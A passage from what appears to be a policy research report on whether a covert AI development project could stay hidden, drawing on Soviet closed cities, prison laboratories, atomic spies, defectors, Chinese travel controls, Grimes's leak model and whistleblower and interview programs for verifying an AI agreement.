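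When the government polled Ozersk's residents in 1989 and again in 1999, they voted to keep the city closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened. Bukharin and colleagues found that people in the closed cities generally valued the fences as protection against crime. These results come from people who had stayed, and by 1999 the Russian economy outside had collapsed. Residents had also been able to leave on passes for decades, so their votes show support for keeping strangers out, not for being confined. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how people felt in 1950.

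Attracting people to the cities was harder than keeping them there. Some prominent scientists left Arzamas-16 because they would have lost the right to live in Moscow if they had stayed, and managers later promised young recruits a Moscow apartment. Even in 2025, Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, accepted that Sarov didn't appeal to young Muscovites and looked for staff at regional universities instead.

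A closed city would have less to offer AI researchers. Well-stocked shops and a private apartment were valuable in a country short of both, but a well-paid researcher in Beijing or San Francisco already has them.

### Life behind the fence at Los Alamos

Los Alamos looked much like a closed city during the war. It had a fence, guards and passes, and from late 1943 censors read the residents' mail. Everyone's address was P.O. Box 1663, Santa Fe, and the birth certificates of babies born there listed it as their birthplace. At first the army also restricted personal travel, though people could shop in Santa Fe, and Richard Feynman spent many weekends visiting his wife in a hospital in Albuquerque.

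Civilian scientists at Los Alamos could resign, as Condon and Rotblat did, and many senior scientists returned to their universities within months of Japan's surrender. Security rules limited what residents could say and whom they could meet, but scientists stayed mainly because they wanted to finish the bomb.

Some of the first scientists at Arzamas-16 later admitted that they had hoped to do their job and go home once the first bomb exploded. Instead, the Soviet Union went on to build a hydrogen bomb and thousands of warheads, and the city stayed closed. An AI project with no obvious end might need to hold people for just as long.

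### Prison laboratories

Starting around 1930, the Soviet secret police put arrested scientists and engineers to work in prison laboratories called sharashki. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the state distrusted specialists who had trained before the revolution, but these specialists had more experience than the younger generation. Prison laboratories let the state use their skills without having to trust them.

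Imprisoned designers sometimes did impressive work. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, led the design of a successful bomber as a prisoner, and his staff included Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space program. Shevyrin's *Unknown Pages of Scientists 'Courts Special Design Offices*, a study of wartime prison design offices in the Urals, concludes that the inmates remained creative and produced important defense inventions.

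Skilled people can do good work in captivity, but this isn't evidence that captivity helps. Many of the prisoners had been doing the same kind of work before their arrest. They also had a strong reason to cooperate, since conditions in an ordinary labor camp were far worse. The secret police sometimes targeted people for arrest because they worked in professions the camps needed, such as geology.

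Coercion probably works worse for AI research than for aircraft design. The guards' superiors could judge a bomber by whether it met its specifications. Most AI research ideas fail even when people try hard, so no one could tell if a resentful researcher kept a promising one private. A state could more easily force people to carry out known procedures, which is most of what a follower's data and infrastructure staff do.

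### German specialists in the Soviet Union

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took about 3,000 specialists from Germany, as Mick recounts in *Serving Two Dictators*. They worked on rockets, aircraft, optics and nuclear science, and only a minority had university degrees. Some went by choice, including the physicist Heinz Barwich, who explained that he was 33 and had no job, three small children and a fourth on the way. But on the night of October 21 to 22, 1946, Soviet troops put some 2,300 of the specialists and their families on trains. According to Air & Space magazine, an officer and an interpreter woke each household, told the family to pack and promised a five-year contract.

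Most of the Germans were fairly comfortable materially, but the authorities kept them isolated and gave most of them little say in what they researched. They spent four to eight years in the Soviet Union, and many didn't get home until 1958, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. Korolev, by then free and building his own rocket team, saw them as potential competitors. Mick points out that Soviet scientists also had patriotic or ideological reasons to work hard, which the Germans lacked. Some Germans still worked very hard during the first years because they wanted their projects to succeed.

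Oleynikov (2000) writes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that how much the German scientists contributed to the Soviet bomb is still controversial. Oleynikov, who led a group at a Russian weapons laboratory, thinks the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without them but built it sooner with their help. The Moscow Times quotes this passage in *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2019). The Germans seem to have helped more with basic research and materials than with the weapon itself.

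The Soviet authorities made foreigners who knew secrets wait before they could go home. The CIA reported that the constant guard irritated the Germans. From 1949 the authorities sent most of the prisoners of war among them to camps for a "cooling off" period before their return. In the fall of 1952, the authorities took all the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off classified work and let them publish for the first time since their arrival. Their knowledge was out of date by the time they left.

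American and British intelligence ran a program called Operation Dragon to find out which Germans were returning from the Soviet Union and when, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history by Lowenhaupt, describes how traces of the Germans helped the agency understand the early Soviet program. The Soviet Union had gained extra skill by taking foreigners by force, but this led to a leak a few years later.

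### China's travel controls on AI staff

China uses only the mildest of these methods on its AI researchers, and outsiders know about this mostly from anonymous sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that the travelers might reveal confidential information. Soon afterward, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to surrender their passports.

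China broadened its travel controls in 2026. Since the start of the year, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarizes a September 28 Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain executives also need approval, even for short trips. These executives work at AI and chip companies that the government considers critical to state security. The same sources expect the list of restricted people to grow.

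China had long limited foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to the South Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). New controls extend similar limits to employees of private companies.

Part of the system is published law. New rules on entering and leaving China took effect in mid-September 2026, and the cabinet said they were meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests. They let the authorities stop engineers, founders and other specialists from leaving if their expertise threatens "industrial and technological security", according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). The reported lists of companies and families, however, are not public.

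The Chinese government had already stopped particular people from leaving. Two Chinese citizens founded the AI start-up Manus in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to get around American limits on investment. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. After Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore office, the Chinese government made Meta undo the deal and barred both founders from leaving China. It did not say which law the sale had broken, as Williams notes in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen*. Other Chinese founders could conclude that a foreign headquarters wouldn't protect them if they or their relatives were in China.

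These controls show that China could stop many of its best AI researchers from leaving without building closed cities. They are not evidence of a covert project, because they apply to well-known people at companies that sell or publish their models, and a government worried only about losing talent and trade secrets to the United States would also have good reason to adopt them.

### How confinement affects recruitment and quality

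Travel controls work best on people who are already prominent, so they give younger researchers a reason to leave before they are. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and emigrating early in their careers. Those already abroad may decide not to come back. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks the limits on skilled workers' travel will do more damage than China's limits on moving money. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she told the broadcaster DW, as Prior reports. These are predictions, and the newest controls are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect.

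A modest loss of people wouldn't stop China from staffing a secret project. If a tenth of the 472 researchers who qualify under the earlier strict assumptions emigrated, a follower team would need to recruit about 10 percent of the rest instead of 9 percent, and a leading team 51 percent instead of 46 percent. The damage would be greater if the people who stayed away were unusually good. Most of DeepSeek's core contributors had some foreign experience, and a travel ban discourages people like them from returning.

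Confinement can also lower the quality of the work, because outsiders can't point out mistakes. The Soviet government dealt with this partly by founding a second weapons design laboratory in 1955, at Snezhinsk in the Urals. Bukharin and colleagues write that it was meant to share the growing workload, to survive if war destroyed the first, and to let the two laboratories review each other's designs. About a third of the staff of the first laboratory, Arzamas-16, moved there. An AI project that copied this arrangement in full would need another 43 researchers for a follower team. They would be hard to find in most countries, and hiring them would double the number of researchers who could reveal the project.

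Isolation would harm an AI team less if an agreement had halted frontier research everywhere, because the team would miss few new results from elsewhere. The team would mainly lose the chance to describe a puzzling failure to an outsider with fresh ideas.

### What outsiders can notice

A city taken off the map is still visible from above. American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet nuclear cities between 1960 and 1972, and the later cameras could pick out objects about six feet across. The pictures often show a clear outer perimeter, a compact modern town inside it, isolated technical areas and a railroad link. Reactors and enrichment plants were easy to recognize, but warhead factories were much less distinctive. An AI laboratory would probably be even harder to identify because it looks like any other office building, though its data center would not look like one.

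Soviet officials worried about such signs from the start. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, rejected one site for the plutonium plant because steam from its cooling towers would be visible from the air in winter. In 1948, local officials moved 18 schools and other institutions out of the area around Ozersk to keep strangers away, and residents of the nearby towns almost certainly noticed the move.

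A closed settlement for an AI project could be far smaller than any of these cities. The nuclear cities had nearly six residents for every nuclear worker, and at that ratio a follower team of 155 would need a settlement of about 900 people. A new fenced village next to a large data center would interest any intelligence service, but a project could use an existing closed town instead. Russia still had 38 of them in 2019, by Siddiqi's count, and 155 newcomers would be hard to notice in Sarov, which had about 83,000 residents in 1999. Closed cities are therefore a useful warning sign only when they are new or growing unexpectedly.

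A travel ban is easier to discover, because the people it affects cancel trips and complain to friends. Bloomberg learned of China's controls within months. But a ban reveals much less about where secret work might be going on. If a government restricts everyone important in the field, members of a hidden team don't stand out from their colleagues when they miss foreign conferences.

An AI agreement could make broad travel bans harder to justify. The draft by Scher and colleagues promises whistleblowers safe passage out of their country. A government can't keep that promise while it decides which AI researchers may leave. Other governments could make ending the bans a condition of the agreement, and if a government refused, they would have a reason to look more closely at the people still unable to leave.

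## Leaks, spies and defectors

People can give away a secret project in several ways. Some talk carelessly, as when an engineer says too much at a party. Thieves take information to sell it or to start a business with it. Spies stay in their jobs and secretly report to a foreign intelligence service. Defectors leave for another country and tell its government everything at once. Others disclose the project publicly by going to the press, usually because they think it is wrong.

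Who learns the secret depends on how it gets out. Careless talk mostly reaches people who don't understand it or don't care, and people who buy stolen secrets may want only the technology. A spy informs one rival government, which keeps quiet to protect the spy, so the public can stay ignorant for decades. Newspapers reach everyone, including governments that already knew and had chosen to do nothing. Under an AI agreement, the secret could also reach inspectors, whose job would be to follow up a credible report, whereas a rival government might prefer to copy the work.

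The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from the American public. Stalin reportedly knew about it long before Harry Truman did, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies, reports that General Groves told Congress after the war that his security system had aimed mainly at preventing leaks and indiscretions, and much less at finding disloyal staff.

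Loose talk was common. From September 1943 the project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases. If the project averaged 100,000 people over the next two years, that was about one case a year for every 130 people. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a column about a mysterious closed town in New Mexico run by Oppenheimer. A leak is useful to an enemy only if it reaches someone who can make sense of it, and neither Germany nor Japan learned from these leaks that the United States was close to having a bomb.

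### Grimes's model of exposure

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Grimes, then at Oxford, wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. In his model, the chance that N people have exposed their secret by year t is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

As in the earlier, simpler model, p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that somebody exposes it within a year. Grimes treats that chance as a constant yearly rate that accumulates over t years.

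He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. His lowest figure comes from PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. PRISM involved 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, so the yearly rate must be at least 0.116, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over bad forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 people and stayed secret for six years, gives 245 in a million.

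The table applies the lowest and highest figures to a secret that must last five years.

| People | Risk at 4.09 in a million | Risk at 245 in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 155 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

The top row is the follower team from earlier sections. At the invented rate of one in a thousand, it had a 54 percent risk over five years. With Grimes's lowest value of p, that risk is negligible. He calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. He meant the model as an argument against enormous conspiracies, but with his lowest p it suggests that a small one could stay secret.

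### What is wrong with the estimate

Three days after the paper came out, a reader with the username nmrqip found a mistake, described in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). When the number of conspirators shrank over time, Grimes's curves showed a falling chance that the conspiracy had already been exposed, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, leaves the results for a constant number of conspirators unchanged, including those in the table.

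Grimes's formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Because it treats a yearly probability as a rate, even an infinite staff would have only a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year. For 50,000 people over five years, the simpler formula used earlier gives 64 percent and Grimes's gives 60 percent. For a group the size of an AI team, the two results are nearly the same.

The value of p is a much bigger problem. Another commenter objected that three cases couldn't yield a general figure when one estimate was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. But each estimate rests on a single event. By the usual 95 percent standard, one exposure after six years is compatible with a typical lifetime for such secrets of anywhere from about one year to more than 160 years.

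Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disputes the headcounts Grimes used to estimate the leak rate, p. The PRISM estimate counts the agency's whole staff of 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. Grimes deliberately used the larger number to keep p low and give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people had known, p would be 409 in a million. Grimes's lowest figure is therefore a rate per employee of a large agency, and it is far too low for a team whose members all know what they are building.

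Hagen also points out that the Tuskegee study ran for 40 years. Grimes counted only the 25 after penicillin became the obvious treatment, arguing that the study was not unethical before then. Counting all 40 lowers p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. The study is a strange example of secrecy, since its doctors published results in medical journals throughout.

Grimes's own cases contradict his assumption that any leak ends the secret. The AT&T technician Mark Klein reported in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Hagen's larger aim is to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, and some of the theories he discusses are poor, but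 his objections to the arithmetic don't depend on them.

### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Grimes's model counts only public exposure. Los Alamos offers a rough way to measure the risk that a rival government finds out.

Klaus Fuchs was a theoretical physicist and a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. He began passing secrets to Moscow in 1941 while working on the British bomb, and continued at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a junior physicist there, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to spy. He said the Soviet Union should keep up with the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Neither man began spying for money, though Fuchs later accepted some.

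Soviet scientists took the reports seriously but checked them laboriously. Getting the plutonium bomb's design from two sources made them more confident that it wasn't a trick. Their first bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of that design. The historian David Holloway thinks that without spies, they would have needed until 1951 or 1952. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spying saved much time, because the checking took so long, but agrees that it removed a lot of uncertainty.

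American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall after the war by reading old Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but Hall didn't, and the government never charged him because it would have had to reveal the codebreaking in court.

Until 1995, the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and David Greenglass, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019). The cables released that year revealed a third, Hall. Klehr and Haynes later identified a fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer. Some people have called Seborer the most damaging of the four, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) disputes this, citing the laboratory's own documents.

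If Los Alamos averaged 2,500 people over the two and a half years before Hiroshima, its four spies amount to one per 1,600 or so person-years. That is about 640 per million person-years, which is more than 150 times Grimes's lowest figure and not far below the invented rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a follower team of 155 would have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one spy in five years.

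The rate of spying at Los Alamos may be too high for an AI project. Many talented scientists in the 1940s sympathized with the Soviet Union, and no government has a comparable following among AI researchers today. Los Alamos is also a biased choice because it is famous for its spies. On the other hand, a historian calculating the rate in 1994 would have known of only two of the four spies now known and got half the figure, and a fifth may still turn up.

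### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of the Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons under civilian cover. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989, saying that the work had come to horrify him. Biopreparat was then about 16 years old, based on the founding date of 1973 that Alibek gives.

Western governments had seen signs of the program before. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and quite a few Western scientists found that plausible. The testimony of Pasechnik, an institute director, was harder to explain away. British officials believed him, and Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the program in 1990. Gorbachev denied it. British and American experts visited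 several institutes in January 1991, but their hosts had cleaned up and gave evasive answers. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik had described it.

Pasechnik's defection helped to cause the next one, Ken Alibek's. Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, was in the Soviet delegation that toured American sites in December 1991 in return for the visits to Soviet ones. He writes in his memoir that the tour convinced him the United States had no secret weapons program, contrary to the KGB's briefings. He left Biopreparat soon afterward and moved to the United States later in 1992. American officials found most of what he told them credible, though some scientists doubted his more dramatic claims. Grimes's model treats each person's decision as independent, but Pasechnik's departure led fairly directly to Alibek's.

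Biopreparat's long secrecy neither confirms nor refutes the model, because nobody knows how many of its staff understood the work. If the Soviet program averaged 30,000 people and all of them understood it, Grimes's lowest p gives a 16 percent chance of staying secret for 16 years. If only a tenth did, the chance is 82 percent.

### Vanunu and Hussein Kamel

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear center, until 1985. He objected to nuclear weapons and to his government's silence about them. In October 1986 London's Sunday Times published his account along with photographs he had taken inside the center. Experts who examined them concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Before publication, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

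Construction at Dimona had begun about 28 years before Vanunu spoke, and by around 1970 American officials had privately concluded that Israel had the bomb and decided to accept it. Vanunu's report was widely believed, but no government acted on it. Israel still doesn't officially acknowledge the weapons.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in August 1995, mainly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. By then, Iraq's biological weapons program had been going for about ten years, and United Nations inspectors had been in the country for four. Within weeks of his defection, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. It also handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on his chicken farm.

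Kamel gets a little too much credit for this. The inspectors had found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could use. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July, a month before he fled, that it had produced biological agents. He also told his questioners that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991. This was true, but American and British leaders ignored that part of his account when they made their case for war in 2003. Kamel went back to Iraq in 1996, and his relatives killed him within days.

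| Person | Position | Main motive | Age of program | Who learned first | Response |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Fuchs | Physicist | Communism | About 1 year | Soviet Union | Checked, then copied |
| Hall | Junior physicist | Fear of an American monopoly | 2 years | Soviet Union | Checked, then copied |
| Vanunu | Technician | Opposition to nuclear weapons | 28 years | The public | Believed, no action |
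| Pasechnik | Institute director | Conscience | 16 years | Britain | Diplomatic pressure, limited visits |
| Alibek | Deputy chief of the agency | Disillusionment | 19 years | United States | Mostly believed |
| Hussein Kamel | Head of weapons programs | Family feud | 10 years | Jordan, then UN inspectors | New admissions within weeks |

The age given for Fuchs is how old the British project was when he first contacted Moscow. Rank seems to affect whether people are believed more than whether they are willing to talk. Junior people talked too, but Vanunu needed photographs to back up his story, while governments were ready to listen to a man who had run an institute.

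### Theft and leaks at AI companies

No covert AI project has come to light, so the AI cases involve companies whose existence was never secret.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company and founding another, and he told investors he could copy Google's supercomputer. He resigned around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after the first upload.

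A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had pointed to his application for a government talent program in Shanghai. The judge found no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to officials there, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

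The former Google engineer was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, but in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

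If the judge is right, Ding was a thief rather than a spy, but someone like him would be a risk to a covert project either way. To raise money with stolen plans, he would have to explain to investors where they came from, which would reveal that the project exists.

Tighter security doesn't rule out theft by insiders. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defense contractor, stole eight secret hacking tools between 2022 and 2025. The case involved a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

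Staff at AI laboratories have also leaked information without selling it. OpenAI developed o1 inside its "tent" system, but the press still reported an early code name, Q*, in November 2023, ten months before the model's release. In July 2024 journalists obtained an internal document about the same project, by then called Strawberry, and learned roughly what it was for but not how it worked. Such leaks are a bad sign for a covert project, which has to hide even its existence and purpose. However, the people who talked risked losing their jobs and perhaps being sued, not a long prison term.

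Other disclosures concerned how companies treated their staff and the dangers of the technology. In May 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI could take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. The company dropped the policy within days. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and several signed anonymously. These people mostly kept technical secrets but spoke up about conduct they thought was wrong. If a project broke an international agreement, people like them would want to report that it existed.

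It can be unclear what counts as a leak. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had removed the sensitive parts of a planning document and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. A covert project couldn't allow even this kind of sharing, because the outsiders would want to know what the plan was for.

### Do large staffs always leak?

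Somebody eventually talked in every one of these weapons programs, and in the larger ones several people did, which supports the staffing argument. But the same cases include programs that ran for 10, 16 and 28 years before an insider's report reached people who hadn't known about them. That is much longer than an AI project might need. The earlier estimates were about one year for the leading team and about five years even for the small team that tries one approach after another.

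The record is discouraging for anyone who has to keep a secret forever. It is also discouraging for the members of an agreement, who need to hear about a secret project in time to stop it. More than two years passed between Pasechnik's report and a Soviet admission, and Vanunu's report never led to an admission from Israel.

Both readings rely on programs that someone exposed. They leave out the secrets that were kept, which nobody can count. Suppose that for each of Grimes's three cases, three similar ones ran equally long and were never exposed. There would then be three exposures in four times as many person-years, and the true value of p would be a quarter of his estimate. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might bias p upward, but argues that his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He also notes that small conspiracies such as Watergate were exposed quickly.

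The table also lacks programs that were stopped quietly. A government that learns of a rival's program from a spy may end it through a private threat or a deal and never say how it knew. Programs that ended this way in their first year would leave little trace, while those that lasted for decades become famous. Leaving out the short-lived ones makes secrets look more durable than they are. Nobody knows which gap is larger, so the long delays in the table are good evidence that a large program can stay hidden for years, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

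The delays might also be shorter under an AI agreement. Of the governments in the table, only Iraq faced inspectors with the right to enter its sites and sanctions that depended on their findings, and it began making new admissions within weeks of Kamel's flight. The Soviet Union could deny Pasechnik's account for two years because the treaty it had signed gave nobody the power to check it. The draft AI agreement provides for inspections, but China and the United States could each block a visit to their own territory, so either might still be able to deny a defector's account as the Soviet Union did.

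## Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence on staff

The members of an AI agreement can actively look for a secret project by making it safer for staff to report it, questioning people who might belong to it, and spying on it. Baker and colleagues treat these as three separate layers of verification that require different amounts of help from the suspected government. None of them needs new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible and ready in less than a year.

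### A safe place to report

A whistleblower program is an office that receives reports of wrongdoing, investigates them, and protects or rewards the people who make them. Under an AI agreement, reaching the office could be hard, because encrypted messages don't protect someone whose government has put a camera in the room or spyware on their computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors secure a building near each AI developer and that relevant employees visit it regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

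The visits could also reveal violations that employees hadn't recognized. An employee would sit at a computer and read what the employer had declared about their work, while a representative of each side supervised without seeing the screen. An engineer who remembered a much larger training run than the declaration listed could tell the inspectors. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets.

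All this requires the government's cooperation, and a state with a covert project would leave the project's members off the visitor list. Inspectors could compare the visitor list with publication records and test whether visitors knew what their jobs required. If the state sent impostors, the impostors could report the deception. But inspectors can't summon people they have never heard of, so they would still need the list of qualified researchers suggested earlier, compiled before the halt.

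Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Besides researchers and data-center crews, those people could include officials, finance staff and legal staff. A project that tried to defeat the monitoring of declared chips might also need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students. Inspectors could give most of them a chance to report.

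### Who reports wrongdoing, and when

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons, at least a third had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive. Their organizations retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them.

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers had understood the general nature of the wrongdoing. Keeping a project's aim from most of its staff would therefore remove most of the likely whistleblowers. Half had first reported the problem inside their own organization. In a covert project, an internal report could be the only one they ever made, because their manager might call security. A whistleblower program would have to persuade people to go to outsiders first.

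At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. But ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. By the earlier estimates, a leading team would have finished in that time, while a small team trying one approach at a time would be a little over halfway.

The sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, and nearly three-quarters of them happened in the United States. It leaves out everyone who considered reporting but decided it was too dangerous. The finding about moral motives is more reliable, because an earlier study of drug-industry whistleblowers, who could expect large payments, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

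### Asylum and rewards

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels and, like the draft agreement, asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Otherwise a government could punish relatives who stayed behind.

The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not protect informants from their own governments.

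Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as an example of how to pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects because of their reports, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, unless the sanctions are very large, because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers.

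That model fits companies better than governments. Suppose a researcher gives up $1 million a year for ten years. The fine would have to be $100 million for a 10 percent award to replace that income, or about $33 million for a 30 percent award. A large AI company could pay either. But a government that broke the agreement might never pay a fine, so the other members would have to fund the reward.

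The notes to the draft agreement warn that such payments might look like paying citizens to betray their own country. A government could refuse to sign for that reason, or tell its public that every whistleblower was a foreign agent. Payments from a fund that all members contributed to might look less like bribery than payments from the US or Chinese government, but they wouldn't remove the objection.

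Money can also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research concluding that rewards may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel strongly about the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker consider the experimental evidence mixed and still favor rewards. In a secret AI project, the most likely whistleblowers would probably already have strong moral reasons, so safe passage for their families would matter more to them than cash.

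Any program would also attract many useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. The draft agreement allows only twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would need enough skilled staff to judge which reports justified one.

### What interviews can reveal

Interviewers look for what people reveal by accident. Members of a hidden team could all memorize the same false account of their past year, but might contradict one another when inspectors asked each of them about the details.

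Inspectors already have some rights to interview people. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them question staff at the sites they visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency has wide authority to interview people in countries that have accepted its stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocols, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But a government still has to make its people available. Baker and colleagues say it is also unclear how reliable interviews are, because that depends on how well the participants can lie.

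Scher suggests research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their own personnel to take polygraph tests, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, expects much worse results in the field.

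Even 98 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors interviewed all of the roughly 10,500 Chinese conference authors counted earlier, and 43 of them belonged to a covert project. The system would flag 42 of the 43, but also 209 innocent people. At 90 percent accuracy, it would flag 39 participants and 1,046 innocent people. Being flagged might justify a closer look at someone, but not an accusation. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

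### Iraq's scientists and their minders

United Nations inspectors learned a lot from interviewing Iraqi weapons scientists in the 1990s, but Iraqi officials, known as minders, sat in and sometimes interrupted, which clearly intimidated some scientists. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private and to take people and their families out of Iraq for interviews.

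Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in Iraq, reported in late January 2003 that all 11 people his team had asked for private interviews had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. He suggested that they might have wanted proof that they had said nothing their government disliked. Three people agreed to private interviews shortly before he visited Baghdad in February, and he called those interviews informative. By March 7, his team had asked 38 people and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. Blix still doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq and planned to hold interviews abroad, but the inspectors had to leave before the invasion later that month.

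The interviews uncovered no hidden weapons, because Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, as Hussein Kamel had said. Scientists who told inspectors that the weapons were gone had been telling the truth. They were reluctant to be interviewed alone because they feared reprisal, but the US government had treated that reluctance as a sign of concealment.

Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's program to enrich uranium with centrifuges, buried key parts and documents in his Baghdad garden after the 1991 Gulf War. He kept them secret and handed them over only after Saddam Hussein had fallen, saying he had feared for his family. The parts were left over from the old program and didn't show that Iraq had restarted it.

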